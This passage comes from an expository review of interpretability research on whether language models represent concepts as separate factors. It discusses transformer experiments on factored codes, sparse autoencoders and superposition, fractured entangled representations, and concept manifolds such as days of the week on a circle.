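Real factors are seldom independent. In a second experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain, so that the symbols from earlier processes changed the behaviour of later ones. An observer who had seen the tokens could still update its belief about each process separately, and the transformer again used about 10 dimensions. A model can therefore use a factored code even when the factors depend on each other. For example, it could represent tense and sentiment separately even if most complaints were about the past, provided that any uncertainty left by the context didn't link the two.

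In the third experiment, Shai and colleagues broke this condition by adding noise. The program replaced some tokens with random ones, at noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. An observer cannot tell a genuine token, which carries information about all five processes, from a random one, which carries none. Because of this uncertainty, the observer's beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, and storing that dependence requires a larger code.

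At every noise level, the models first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this code was not the best for prediction, and later expanded. With noise of up to 5%, the final codes differed only slightly from those without noise. At 10% and above, the models used more and more dimensions to reach better predictions. Even the noisiest case stayed closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

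Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring. The early collapse is good evidence for this in the sense that training reaches the factored code first. But this may simply be because a learner picks up the largest gains first, and tracking each process separately probably improves prediction more than tracking the links between them. The later expansion matters just as much for language, because further training partly undoes the separation when separation makes predictions worse.

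The effect also appears in two older kinds of network, but it is clearer in transformers. The team trained plain recurrent networks (RNNs) and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which both read a sequence one step at a time, and linear maps recovered all five processes in each. An RNN of width 32 closely matched the transformer, with 10 dimensions covering about 95% of the variance, but one of width 64 used around 16. LSTMs also spread the variance over more dimensions, even at width 32. An RNN of width 256 had enough dimensions for the joint code, but its representation was still closer to the factored one.

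All these networks are small, and the data are artificial. The analyses also relied on knowing the factors in advance, since the regressions used the true beliefs and the test for perpendicular subspaces required control over each process. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that finding such subspaces without this knowledge will take new tools.

They still consider it plausible that larger models factor their representations, because the number of dimensions saved grows so quickly with the number of processes. A hundred independent processes with three states each would need 200 dimensions in factored form and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in joint form. A model with a few thousand dimensions could not store the joint form, though it might store a compromise that keeps some of the links between processes. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic and propose that ordinary training produces fractured,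 entangled representations.

### Models trained on ordinary text

For natural text, nobody can compute the ideal beliefs or hold every factor but one fixed, so the evidence is less direct. *Beyond the Black Box* reviews several studies that found linear structure in trained language models. Gurnee and Tegmark found it for places and dates, and Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separated true from false statements across different topics. Another team probed a model at intervals during pretraining and found that concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early. This happened before any later tuning, which fits the idea that prediction itself produces the structure.

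These studies show that a linear probe can find a concept, but they provide less evidence that the concept is separate from others. Liu and colleagues tested for separation with their 27 word pairs, using models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families. For each concept, they computed a difference vector from the pairs and trained a linear classifier. They scaled the difference vectors and classifier weights to length 1, then took the dot product of every difference vector with every set of weights. The products were high when the two belonged to the same concept and low otherwise. The pattern held when they used half the pairs for the differences and the other half for the classifiers. They also used shuffled labels as a control.

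The agreement within each concept is good evidence that differences and probes pick out the same direction. The low products between concepts are weaker evidence that training separates them. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so unrelated concepts would look separate anyway. The word pairs also mostly concern grammar and translation, though the team later added eight noisier pairs, including good against bad and authentic against fake, and saw the same general pattern.

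A more practical test is to extract a separated code from an existing model without retraining it. In *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (2021), Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace did this with BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. They learned masks that switched individual weights or hidden units on or off, and left all other parameters unchanged. The resulting codes were often better disentangled than those from methods that could adjust every parameter, including a VAE built on top of BERT. They were also fairly robust to changes in the correlations between attributes and labels. BERT must therefore already have contained much of the needed structure, though the masks still had to be trained to select it.

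## The case that sparse autoencoders can recover the factors

The theorems about next-token prediction leave the concept directions mixed by an unknown matrix, and the experiments that found separate directions relied on labels or on factors known in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find the directions without labels or known factors. It assumes that most properties are absent from most texts. For example, few sentences mention a bridge or are written in Welsh. If so, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and an SAE may be able to recover the list by searching for such sums.

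### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines superposition as a layer representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input whose strength is zero when the property is absent. The layer's activation is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features. Their directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, so any two of them have a dot product of −0.5. To read the features, take the dot product of the activation with each direction and set negative results to zero. (Neural networks often apply this threshold, which is called a ReLU.)

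| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₁ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | w₁ + w₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The threshold recovers a single active feature exactly. When two features are active, it finds both, but at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, so the activation is the same as if none were present.

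The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is active half the time, independently of the others, only 43% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If each is active 1% of the time, the figure is 99%.

Larger layers have room for many more features. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. When features use these directions, each active feature interferes only slightly with the readings of the others.

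### Whether training produces superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would learn this arrangement. They generated lists of feature strengths x, in which each entry was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed each list to h = Wx and reconstructed it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The loss was the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance I.

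A network with two dimensions for five features of different importance stored more of the features when they were active less often. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

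The loss explains the change. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, the loss is

I_i(1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(w_j·w_i + b_j)².

The first term rewards the network for representing the feature, and the second penalizes interference with the others. In the triangle the dot products are negative, so with zero bias the ReLU removes the interference and the loss is zero. Without the ReLU, the same directions would give a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for every such input. Leaving out one of the three features would give an average loss of only 0.33, so a purely linear network does better by dropping a feature than by using the triangle. Negative biases can also remove small positive interference.

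*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) later proved upper and lower bounds on the loss in this kind of model. The bounds are tight when features are very rare, and they support some of the original findings. But the experimenters chose the features and their sparsity, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalize to real networks.

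They were also unsure how to define a feature. They tentatively defined it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. People may not be able to name such a property, so even a perfect list of features might not match a linguist's list of factors.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

The method for undoing superposition comes from neuroscience. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small image patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to build any patch of a natural photograph. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recounts that these sparse codes explained the response patterns of simple cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges.

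Sparse coding alternates between two steps. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe them for neural activations:

1. Hold the dictionary of directions fixed. For each activation, find the code that minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute strengths.
2. Hold the codes fixed, and adjust the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. Every direction keeps a length of 1, since otherwise the learner could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

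The first step requires a separate search for every activation, which is slow for billions of tokens. An SAE replaces the search with a single layer of a neural network. The standard version, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out, is

- encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
- decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
- loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Each column, with its strength z_i on a given input, is one SAE feature. Training adjusts all the SAE's weights by gradient descent and leaves the language model unchanged.

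*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) trained SAEs of a typical size on the small language model Pythia-160M. Each SAE rewrites an activation of 768 numbers using 40 of 4,096 directions. Training on 512 million activations took about four hours.

The last term of the loss is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the strengths (which are already non-negative here). *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes its effect as competition, since a feature must reduce the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty also shrinks the strengths. If an activation has strength a along a single direction and the autoencoder assigns it strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.8, and anything below 0.2 becomes 0.

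Later designs try to avoid this shrinkage:

- A gated SAE uses one calculation to decide which features are active and another to estimate their strengths.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each activation and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, but it uses the same number of features for a comma as for a difficult technical term.
- BatchTopK shares the total number of active features across a batch of activations, so some can have more than others.
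- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Values above the threshold pass through at full size, and values below it become zero.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against ranking these designs by reconstruction error alone. They cite an experiment with 128 known features, in which a feature counted as recovered if the cosine between its direction and a learned one reached 0.9. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. A larger k always allows better reconstruction, so a researcher who chose k by reconstruction error would have chosen the worse dictionary, and nobody knows the right k for a real language model.

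### A different prior from beta-VAE's

SAEs and beta-VAE both compress and reconstruct data under a constraint, but they differ in nearly every other respect.

| | beta-VAE | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the factors | They are independent | Most are absent from any one input |
| Size of the code | Narrow: typically ten latents for an image of 4,096 pixels | Wide: for example, 4,096 features for 768 numbers |
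| Data | Raw images | Activations of a trained model |
| Decoder | A deep network | One matrix and a bias |
| Limit on the code | Noise and a price on information | Few active features, or a small total strength |

The simple decoder matters most for the impossibility theorem, which depends on a decoder that can undo nonlinear mixing. An SAE's decoder can only add directions together. If the language model already represents the factors as directions, the remaining problem is linear, and linear problems have solutions that nonlinear ICA lacks. But the SAE can't recover sentiment if the model has stored it as a product with tense, as in code C, because that would require multiplying the two.

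Sparsity also allows factors to be correlated. A dictionary can represent complaints and the past tense separately even if they often occur together, whereas a penalty on total correlation would discourage separate representations that are active together so often.

But an SAE still relies on a prior, applied when analysing the model's activations rather than when training the model, and that prior can be wrong for the factors in question. In the tense-and-sentiment example, the four kinds of sentence have activations at the four corners of a square. One dictionary has entries for past, present, positive and negative, and uses two of them at strength 1 for each sentence, for an L1 penalty of 2. Another has one entry for each corner, such as "past and positive", and uses a single entry at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. Both dictionaries have four entries and reconstruct every activation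 perfectly, but the L1 penalty favours the second, which doesn't separate tense from sentiment. A TopK SAE with k = 1 must also use the second dictionary to reconstruct the activations perfectly, because it can use only one entry per sentence.

A limited dictionary size makes an SAE less likely to learn a separate entry for every combination of factors. Ten binary factors need 20 entries if each value has its own, but 1,024 if each combination does. An SAE without room for all the combinations must reuse entries across them, which favours separate factors. However, the sparsity assumption fits a factor like "mentions a bridge" much better than tense, because almost every sentence has a tense.

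### When only one sparse code fits

Suppose the dictionary is known and two different codes, each with at most k active entries, give the same activation. Subtracting one code from the other gives a combination of at most 2k dictionary vectors that adds up to zero. If no 2k or fewer dictionary vectors can cancel this way, no two codes with at most k active entries give the same activation.

In the triangle, no two directions can cancel, so a code with one active feature is unique. A code with two active features may not be, because all three directions together cancel, which makes w₁ + w₂ the same vector as −w₃. The rule against negative strengths excludes −w₃, so the sparsest answer is features 1 and 2, both at full strength. A full search would recover this pair, which the simple threshold found only at half strength. No method can recover all three features when they are equally strong,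 because the activation is then zero.

Real activations contain noise, so the entries must be far from cancelling, rather than just not cancelling exactly. The usual requirement is the restricted isometry property. For some small δ, and for every code z with few active entries, the squared length of the reconstruction must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of z. Any small group of directions must then be nearly perpendicular to one another.

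A standard guarantee of this kind uses μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two dictionary directions. If a code has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features, it is the unique sparsest code for the vector it reconstructs. For the triangle, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, μ must be at least 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active features, fewer than the 40 that the Pythia SAE uses.

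Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives more hopeful results for typical dictionaries. As Klindt and colleagues explain, M dimensions are enough to recover K active features out of N with high probability if M exceeds a constant times K log(N/K). This means the total number of features matters much less than the number active at once. Ignoring the constant, 40 active features out of 4,096 need about 185 dimensions, and 40 out of 40 million need only about 553.

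All of this assumes a known dictionary. Learning the dictionary also requires varied data. If two features always appear together at the same relative strength, the data contain only their sum and don't show how to split it. Nelson and colleagues assume that, for every dictionary entry, two randomly chosen activations have some chance of sharing that entry and no other. Locatello's earlier theorem about pairs of images makes almost the same assumption about the factors that the two images share, so in both cases overlaps isolate one component at a time.

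### What theory proves about sparse autoencoders

Klindt and colleagues combine two bodies of theory to argue for using sparse autoencoders. Identifiability theorems show that some networks trained to classify objects represent the underlying variables up to a linear map. Compressed sensing shows that sparse methods can undo such a map when few variables are active at once. Together, these results would explain why a sparse autoencoder could find the true factors in a model that never received labels for them.

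The linear theorem that Klindt and colleagues use does not yet cover superposition. It requires as many dimensions as underlying variables, and a model in superposition has fewer. They acknowledge this, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same objection. The paper adds that a wide dictionary supplies candidate directions but doesn't show that they are the model's own features. The theorem is also limited to classifiers and doesn't cover next-token predictors.

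Another problem is that an SAE's single-layer encoder cannot recover sparse codes as well as a full search can, according to a proof cited by Klindt and colleagues. The triangle gives a short version of the proof. The encoder's output for feature 1 is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, followed by a ReLU. It should equal 1 for the activations w₁, w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + w₃. Before the ReLU, the output must then also be 1 at their average, which is two-thirds of w₁. Since it is 1 at both w₁ and two-thirds of w₁, it is 1 everywhere on the line through both points, including at the zero activation, where no feature needs to be active. So no choice of weights can read feature 1 correctly in every case, even with a perfect dictionary.

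Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied recovery in a simplified SAE with no biases and no L1 penalty, in which the decoder is the transpose of the encoder. In one of their examples, the triangle with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so it loses two of the three features. A full search would do better but still return the wrong strengths (0.4, 0.2 and 0).

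Their positive result applies when features are extremely sparse. As the chance of a feature being active approaches zero, almost every nonzero input has only one active feature. They state that the best SAE is then unique and recovers the features exactly, provided no two feature directions have a positive dot product.

The uniqueness claim can fail without a penalty. Suppose four features in two dimensions point east, west, north and south. An SAE whose directions point north-east, south-west, north-west and south-east also reconstructs each feature perfectly, but with two active entries instead of one. An L1 penalty would resolve this, since it is 1 for the correct dictionary and 1.41 for the rotated one. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can satisfy the condition on dot products, so the result also does not cover an SAE with more than five times as many features as dimensions.

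Nelson and colleagues require only that two SAEs trained on the same data agree, apart from the order and signs of their entries. This is weaker than requiring an SAE to find the model's true features, because two SAEs can agree without being right. But if they disagree, at least one is wrong.

Their negative theorem shows that even a fixed dictionary does not always determine the code. If the dictionary contains four different directions in the same plane, an activation in that plane has at least two codes with two active entries each. Two encoders can therefore reconstruct the data equally well using different features.

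Their positive theorem adds conditions that prevent this. The reconstruction error must be low, the active entries must co-occur in varied combinations with varied strengths, and the restricted isometry property must hold for the entries active in any two observed activations. This last condition is much weaker than the usual version, which covers every possible combination, and researchers can estimate how well it holds from a sample of data. Under these conditions the two dictionaries and their codes must nearly match, and the gap shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While checking the proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, the team found that one assumption about variety was too weak and strengthened it.

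The theory was tested on artificial activations made from 4,096 known random directions in 768 dimensions. The figures below compare SAEs trained from different random seeds. Overlap is the number of entries active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Reconstruction error | Mean cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
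| TopK with negative strengths allowed | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| The same, with a penalty for non-isometry and a five-step encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is encouraging because it shows that an ordinary gradient-trained SAE can find an essentially unique solution in a dictionary of realistic size. The second row supports the argument about encoders, since the learned directions nearly agree but the single-step encoder often activates different ones. When the team applied a standard sparse-coding search to the same dictionaries, the overlap rose from 0.49 to 0.91.

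The poor result for plain TopK is less informative because 4,096 entries were too few for it. The artificial features could have negative strengths, and a plain TopK SAE needs a second entry in the opposite direction to represent those.

The near-perfect result did not hold on real activations. On Pythia-160M, the design in the last row again had the lowest reconstruction error, but that error was 0.148 instead of 0.001, and the overlap between seeds was only 0.38. TopK with negative strengths allowed had the highest overlap, 0.63. The theorem guarantees agreement only when the error is low, so it has little bearing on these models.

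### Evidence from language

Sparse codes made word representations easier to interpret before anyone applied them to large language models. Klindt and colleagues review a 2012 study by Murphy and others that turned dense word vectors into sparse, non-negative ones. In word intrusion tests, people see a coordinate's top words plus one that does not belong, and they can spot the intruder easily if the top words share a clear meaning. Precision was 46% for the dense vectors and 92% for the sparse ones. Both kinds predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, so the sparse vectors were apparently easier to interpret without holding much more information. In 2015 Faruqui and others reported a smaller gain, from 57% to 71%.

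These are still some of the clearest results in favour of sparsity, because people did the judging and the baseline was a dense representation. However, the results concern single words, and a transformer's activations also have to represent context.

In 2023 two groups, led by Hoagy Cunningham and Trenton Bricken, showed that SAEs could find interpretable features in the activations of small transformers. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3, a much larger commercial model. Klindt and colleagues note that SAE dictionaries from this period reached tens of millions of features, and that some of Templeton's features responded to the same subject in both text and images. Such features probably detect more than particular words.

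Researchers often interpret a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what those texts share. This can mislead, because a description that fits the strongest examples may fail for weaker ones. A feature that seems to be about bridges might also respond, less strongly, to other landmarks. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore consider a label weak evidence if it is based only on selected activating examples. They want descriptions to predict a feature's behaviour on new texts, including texts chosen to resemble the concept without containing it.

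Automated scoring provides some evidence that SAE features are interpretable. One language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description. Another uses the description to predict whether other texts will activate the feature. Cui and colleagues applied this test to TopK SAEs at all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, and the predictions were between 71.6% and 79.5% accurate across layers. Many SAE features are therefore regular enough that a short description helps predict when they activate. Changing the loss to give more weight to features that seemed to have a single meaning raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points. But both versions were SAEs, so the comparison does not show how much either improves on the raw activations.

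Tests with known concepts measure recovery more directly. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE codes scored much higher on DCI than raw coordinates. This is among the best evidence of this kind because the test covered tense and sentiment, for which the sparsity assumption is doubtful. Nelson and colleagues used a benchmark that checks whether SAE features can identify concepts specified in advance, and their four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909. The overlap between codes from different seeds varied far more across designs, from 0.38 to 0.63. Evidently, different dictionaries can be good at recognizing the same labelled concepts.

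*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used concepts that combined a word with its grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. It measured feature quality as the probability that an SAE feature activates more strongly on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. Ordinary TopK SAEs and SAEs trained with labels for these concepts both reconstructed the activations well, and the SAEs trained with labels also achieved high feature quality. The model's activations therefore contain a sparse set of directions that matches the chosen concepts, and the remaining difficulty is getting an SAE to find that set without labels.

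## The case that language models' representations are not made of separate factors

A sparse autoencoder can fail to find the right directions because the search method is poor or because the model has no such directions. Several groups of researchers defend versions of the second explanation. One group argues that ordinary training yields networks that are disorganized inside even when every output is correct. Others find concepts arranged along circles and curves, which no single direction can represent. A more basic doubt is that the concepts in language may depend on one another too heavily for independent factors to be a sensible target.

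### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) takes its main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from its own network, which received the coordinates of a pixel and returned its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the site altered or combined the chosen networks to make the next 15. The networks started small and grew over the generations, and one line of descent ended in a picture of a skull.

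The researchers then trained a second network to draw the same skull. It had the same layers as the evolved network but started with random weights, and they ran gradient descent for 100,000 steps on the error over all 256 × 256 pixels. The two skulls look identical. Because each network's only input is a position in the picture, one can also draw any hidden neuron's activation as a picture, and these pictures differ completely between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output.

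The two networks also respond differently to changes in a single weight. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another produces a wink, while the rest of the skull stays intact. In the trained network, the changes only distort the picture.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that conventional training usually produces what they call a fractured entangled representation. In such a representation, the network stores one regularity several times in unconnected pieces (fractured), and parts that should be independent affect one another (entangled). The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has one mechanism and independent capabilities stay separate.

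The function y = |x|, from *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026), illustrates the terms. Its slope is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. All three formulas below compute |x| exactly, where r(x) is the ReLU threshold applied to x. In this example, further training uses only positive inputs, with a target slope of 0.5, and can change only the weights shown.

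| Formula | Weights before | Weights after | Steepness for negative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| k·(r(x) + r(−x)) | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a·r(x) + b·r(−x) | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 0.5, b = 1 | 1 |
| c·r(x) − e·x | c = 2, e = 1 | c = 1.75, e = 1.25 | 1.25 |

The first formula is unified because one weight sets the steepness of both sides, so the function stays symmetric. The second is fractured because it stores the steepness twice and training updates only one copy. In the third, the weight e affects both sides, so flattening the right side makes the left side steeper.

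The first formula is better only if symmetry is the regularity that matters. If the two slopes were separate factors, the second formula would be the well-factored one, and we can't tell from the function alone which description is right. Lehman and Stanley accept a version of this point. They note that between −1 and 1, |x| is also one stretch of a repeating triangle wave, and that a network built on that idea would vary in different but equally orderly ways.

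This weakens the comparison of the skulls. A single picture of a skull doesn't show that mouths open, so gradient descent could not learn that factor from it. The evolved network also had information from the people who chose between variations for many generations. Their selection is a form of supervision about which variations count, although Kumar and colleagues are impressed that the network arrived at a movable mouth without examples of moving mouths. Symmetry is a fairer test because it is visible in the picture, and the trained network still did not build it in.

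The disorder might also be an artefact of looking at single neurons. If the trained network had a rotated code, like code B, its neurons would look mixed even though each factor had its own direction. To check this, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its principal components, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, which is equivalent to changing one weight after randomly rotating the layer. The evolved skull still varied sensibly, while the trained one still lost its structure. These checks make a simple rotation unlikely, though random directions would seldom find a few orderly ones in an otherwise disorderly space, and Kumar and colleagues judged by eye which changes looked sensible.

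### Whether the disorder has consequences

Lehman and Stanley looked for a measurable disadvantage in catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old abilities when they learn something new. They trained a network on part of a picture, for example to open a skull's mouth, then trained it back to the original, and repeated the cycle 30 times. Afterwards they measured the damage to the part they had left out of training. On four such changes to evolved pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, the evolved networks forgot less than ordinary trained networks, even after a search for the ordinary networks' best size, depth and optimizer.

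The advantage depended on the target image. When it was a large X painted on one side of the skull, every network forgot a lot. The four favourable targets also came from changing single weights in the evolved networks, which could have made the test too easy for those networks. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model draw a new open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved network forgot less on these too, though Lehman and Stanley add that not every generated target worked equally well.

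The more spare neurons the evolved networks were given, the more they forgot. This fits the idea that gradient descent uses spare capacity for local fixes. It is also a reason for concern about large models, which have far more capacity than any picture network, but nobody has run the same test on them.

### From small picture networks to language models

Kumar and colleagues' evidence on language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but made errors when asked to do the same with words in a sentence. The word task has an added difficulty, however, because replacing a word can make the words around it ungrammatical. Outputs also reveal little about internal structure, as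 the skulls illustrate. Correct answers do not rule out a fractured network, so a few wrong answers from older models are weak evidence for one.

Studies of internal computation are stronger evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite a transformer trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations encode the state of the board, but later analysis found that it works out that state with a large collection of local rules. One rule applies only if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. They also cite work that found language models do arithmetic with heuristics that hold over limited ranges, rather than with one general procedure.

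The Othello result suggests how both sides could be right. Most of the case that next-token prediction produces disentangled representations concerns activations, and whether each factor has a direction or subspace that a probe can read. Kumar and colleagues ask whether the weights compute each factor with a single mechanism. A model could therefore have a separate direction for "this square is occupied" but compute its value through many unrelated mechanisms.

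The most direct reply about activations comes from Shai and colleagues. Their small transformers represented each of five hidden processes in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others, even when they had room for a joint code. Their training data showed how each process varied independently of the others, information that a single picture of a skull doesn't provide. Kumar and colleagues concede that enough varied data might turn a fractured representation into a unified one, but they worry that data are always sparse at the frontier of knowledge, where a good representation would be most valuable.

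A different reply is that gradient descent can do better with help. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained an autoencoder alongside the main network to compress its activations, and the main network was penalized for activations that compressed badly. The autoencoder learned only from the activations it already reconstructed best, so that it would model the regular patterns and the other activations would have to move towards them. With this penalty, networks trained to draw Picbreeder's butterfly had visibly more symmetric neurons, although the results varied with the random seed and the butterfly's small body came out slightly wrong.

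Sheppard and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, a task on which networks memorize the training examples long before they get new ones right. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median run needed 98,000 steps to generalize. Adding the best version of the new penalty cut this to 8,000. Some versions that used an autoencoder with fixed random weights also helped, and one cut the median to 33,000, so part of the gain may come from any pressure towards few dimensions. Sheppard and colleagues leave language models to future work. If the method carries over to them, it will support the beta-VAE tradition as much as its rivals, since the improvement comes from a preference the designers added to training.

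### Days on a circle

Some concepts do not fit a single direction, even in a well-organized model. The days of the week, for example, have no highest value, because Monday follows Sunday. Engels and others reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days in a circle. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and others described a curve that represents position in a line of text.

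Suppose a model places the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that step to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and still closer to Thursday than to any other day. No single vector moves every day forward by one, but a rotation of the plane by 51 degrees does. A probe for "Wednesday" would still work perfectly, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the rest. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence about whether a concept is represented as a direction or a curve.

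Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they wrote sentences from a template so that little besides the concept changed, then applied PCA to the activations at layer 19. Days, ages, temperatures and colours formed smooth low-dimensional shapes, which they call manifolds, with similar values close together.

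They then shifted activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's next-word probabilities also changed smoothly. This is good evidence that later layers use these regions of activation space, but weaker evidence that the curvature matters, because a straight step between neighbouring days stays close to the circle.

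### What happens when a sparse autoencoder meets a curve

The sparsity penalty encourages an autoencoder to split the circle into separate entries. With one dictionary entry per day, each sentence uses a single entry at strength 1. With four entries pointing along the positive and negative axes of the plane, the strengths for a day add up to 1.27 on average. The penalty is therefore lower for the first dictionary, in which nothing marks the seven entries as parts of one cycle.

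Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a shape. It captures the shape if a small fixed group of entries reconstructs every point on it. The group can have no more entries than the number of dimensions in the space the shape occupies. The SAE shatters the shape if different entries cover different stretches with almost no overlap. Dilution is between the two, with many redundant entries covering overlapping stretches and no small group being enough to reconstruct the whole shape.

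Their theorem applies when a shape occupies k dimensions and k dictionary entries span exactly that space. If the absolute cosine between any two dictionary entries is below 1/(2k − 1), an ideal sparse search with low reconstruction error will capture the shape. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. However, a trained encoder is not an ideal search, and SAE feature strengths cannot be negative. Two directions with non-negative strengths can only produce points in the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three entries and cannot meet the definition of capture.

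In a controlled test, Bhalla and colleagues embedded 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK SAEs on sparse sums of them. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active entries per input and did worse with fewer or more.

The team trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the shapes compactly. Reconstructing a shape took many more entries than its dimension, an excess that the restriction on negative strengths does not seem to fully explain, and the team classifies this as dilution. For days of the week, features specialized in particular days. For years, some features became active every ten years, following the final digit, and others tracked the decade.

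Those features make sense, because the final digit and the decade are reasonable factors of a written year, as is position along a timeline. Bhalla and colleagues complain that someone who inspects one such feature would not learn that it belongs to a larger object.

They therefore try to reassemble the groups. Their method records which features are active together across many inputs and fits an Ising model, a formula from physics that gives each pair of features a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two features tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active overall. Features that cover the same shape should have strong couplings, whether positive or negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.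 Comparing the directions of the features, as earlier work had done, failed to separate the groups. But this comparison used only three features for each of three concepts, and the team regards the method as a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the couplings.

### Whether a factor can own a subspace

Defenders of separate factors can answer that a circle is a single factor with two dimensions. Higgins and colleagues' symmetry definition allows each factor a subspace of any size, and a circle satisfies it if moving to the next day rotates one plane and changes nothing outside that plane. Splitting the plane into its two coordinates would not produce independent factors, because each coordinate limits the values the other can take, even though the two are uncorrelated.

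The answer is sound, and circles by themselves refute only the claim that every concept is a direction. But the answer needs two restrictions. First, the subspace must be small. If it could be any size, even code C, which stores sentiment multiplied by tense, would qualify, because the whole plane could be assigned to a single factor called "kind of sentence". Second, other factors must not move the activation within the subspace, or the subspace would not belong to the day of the week alone.

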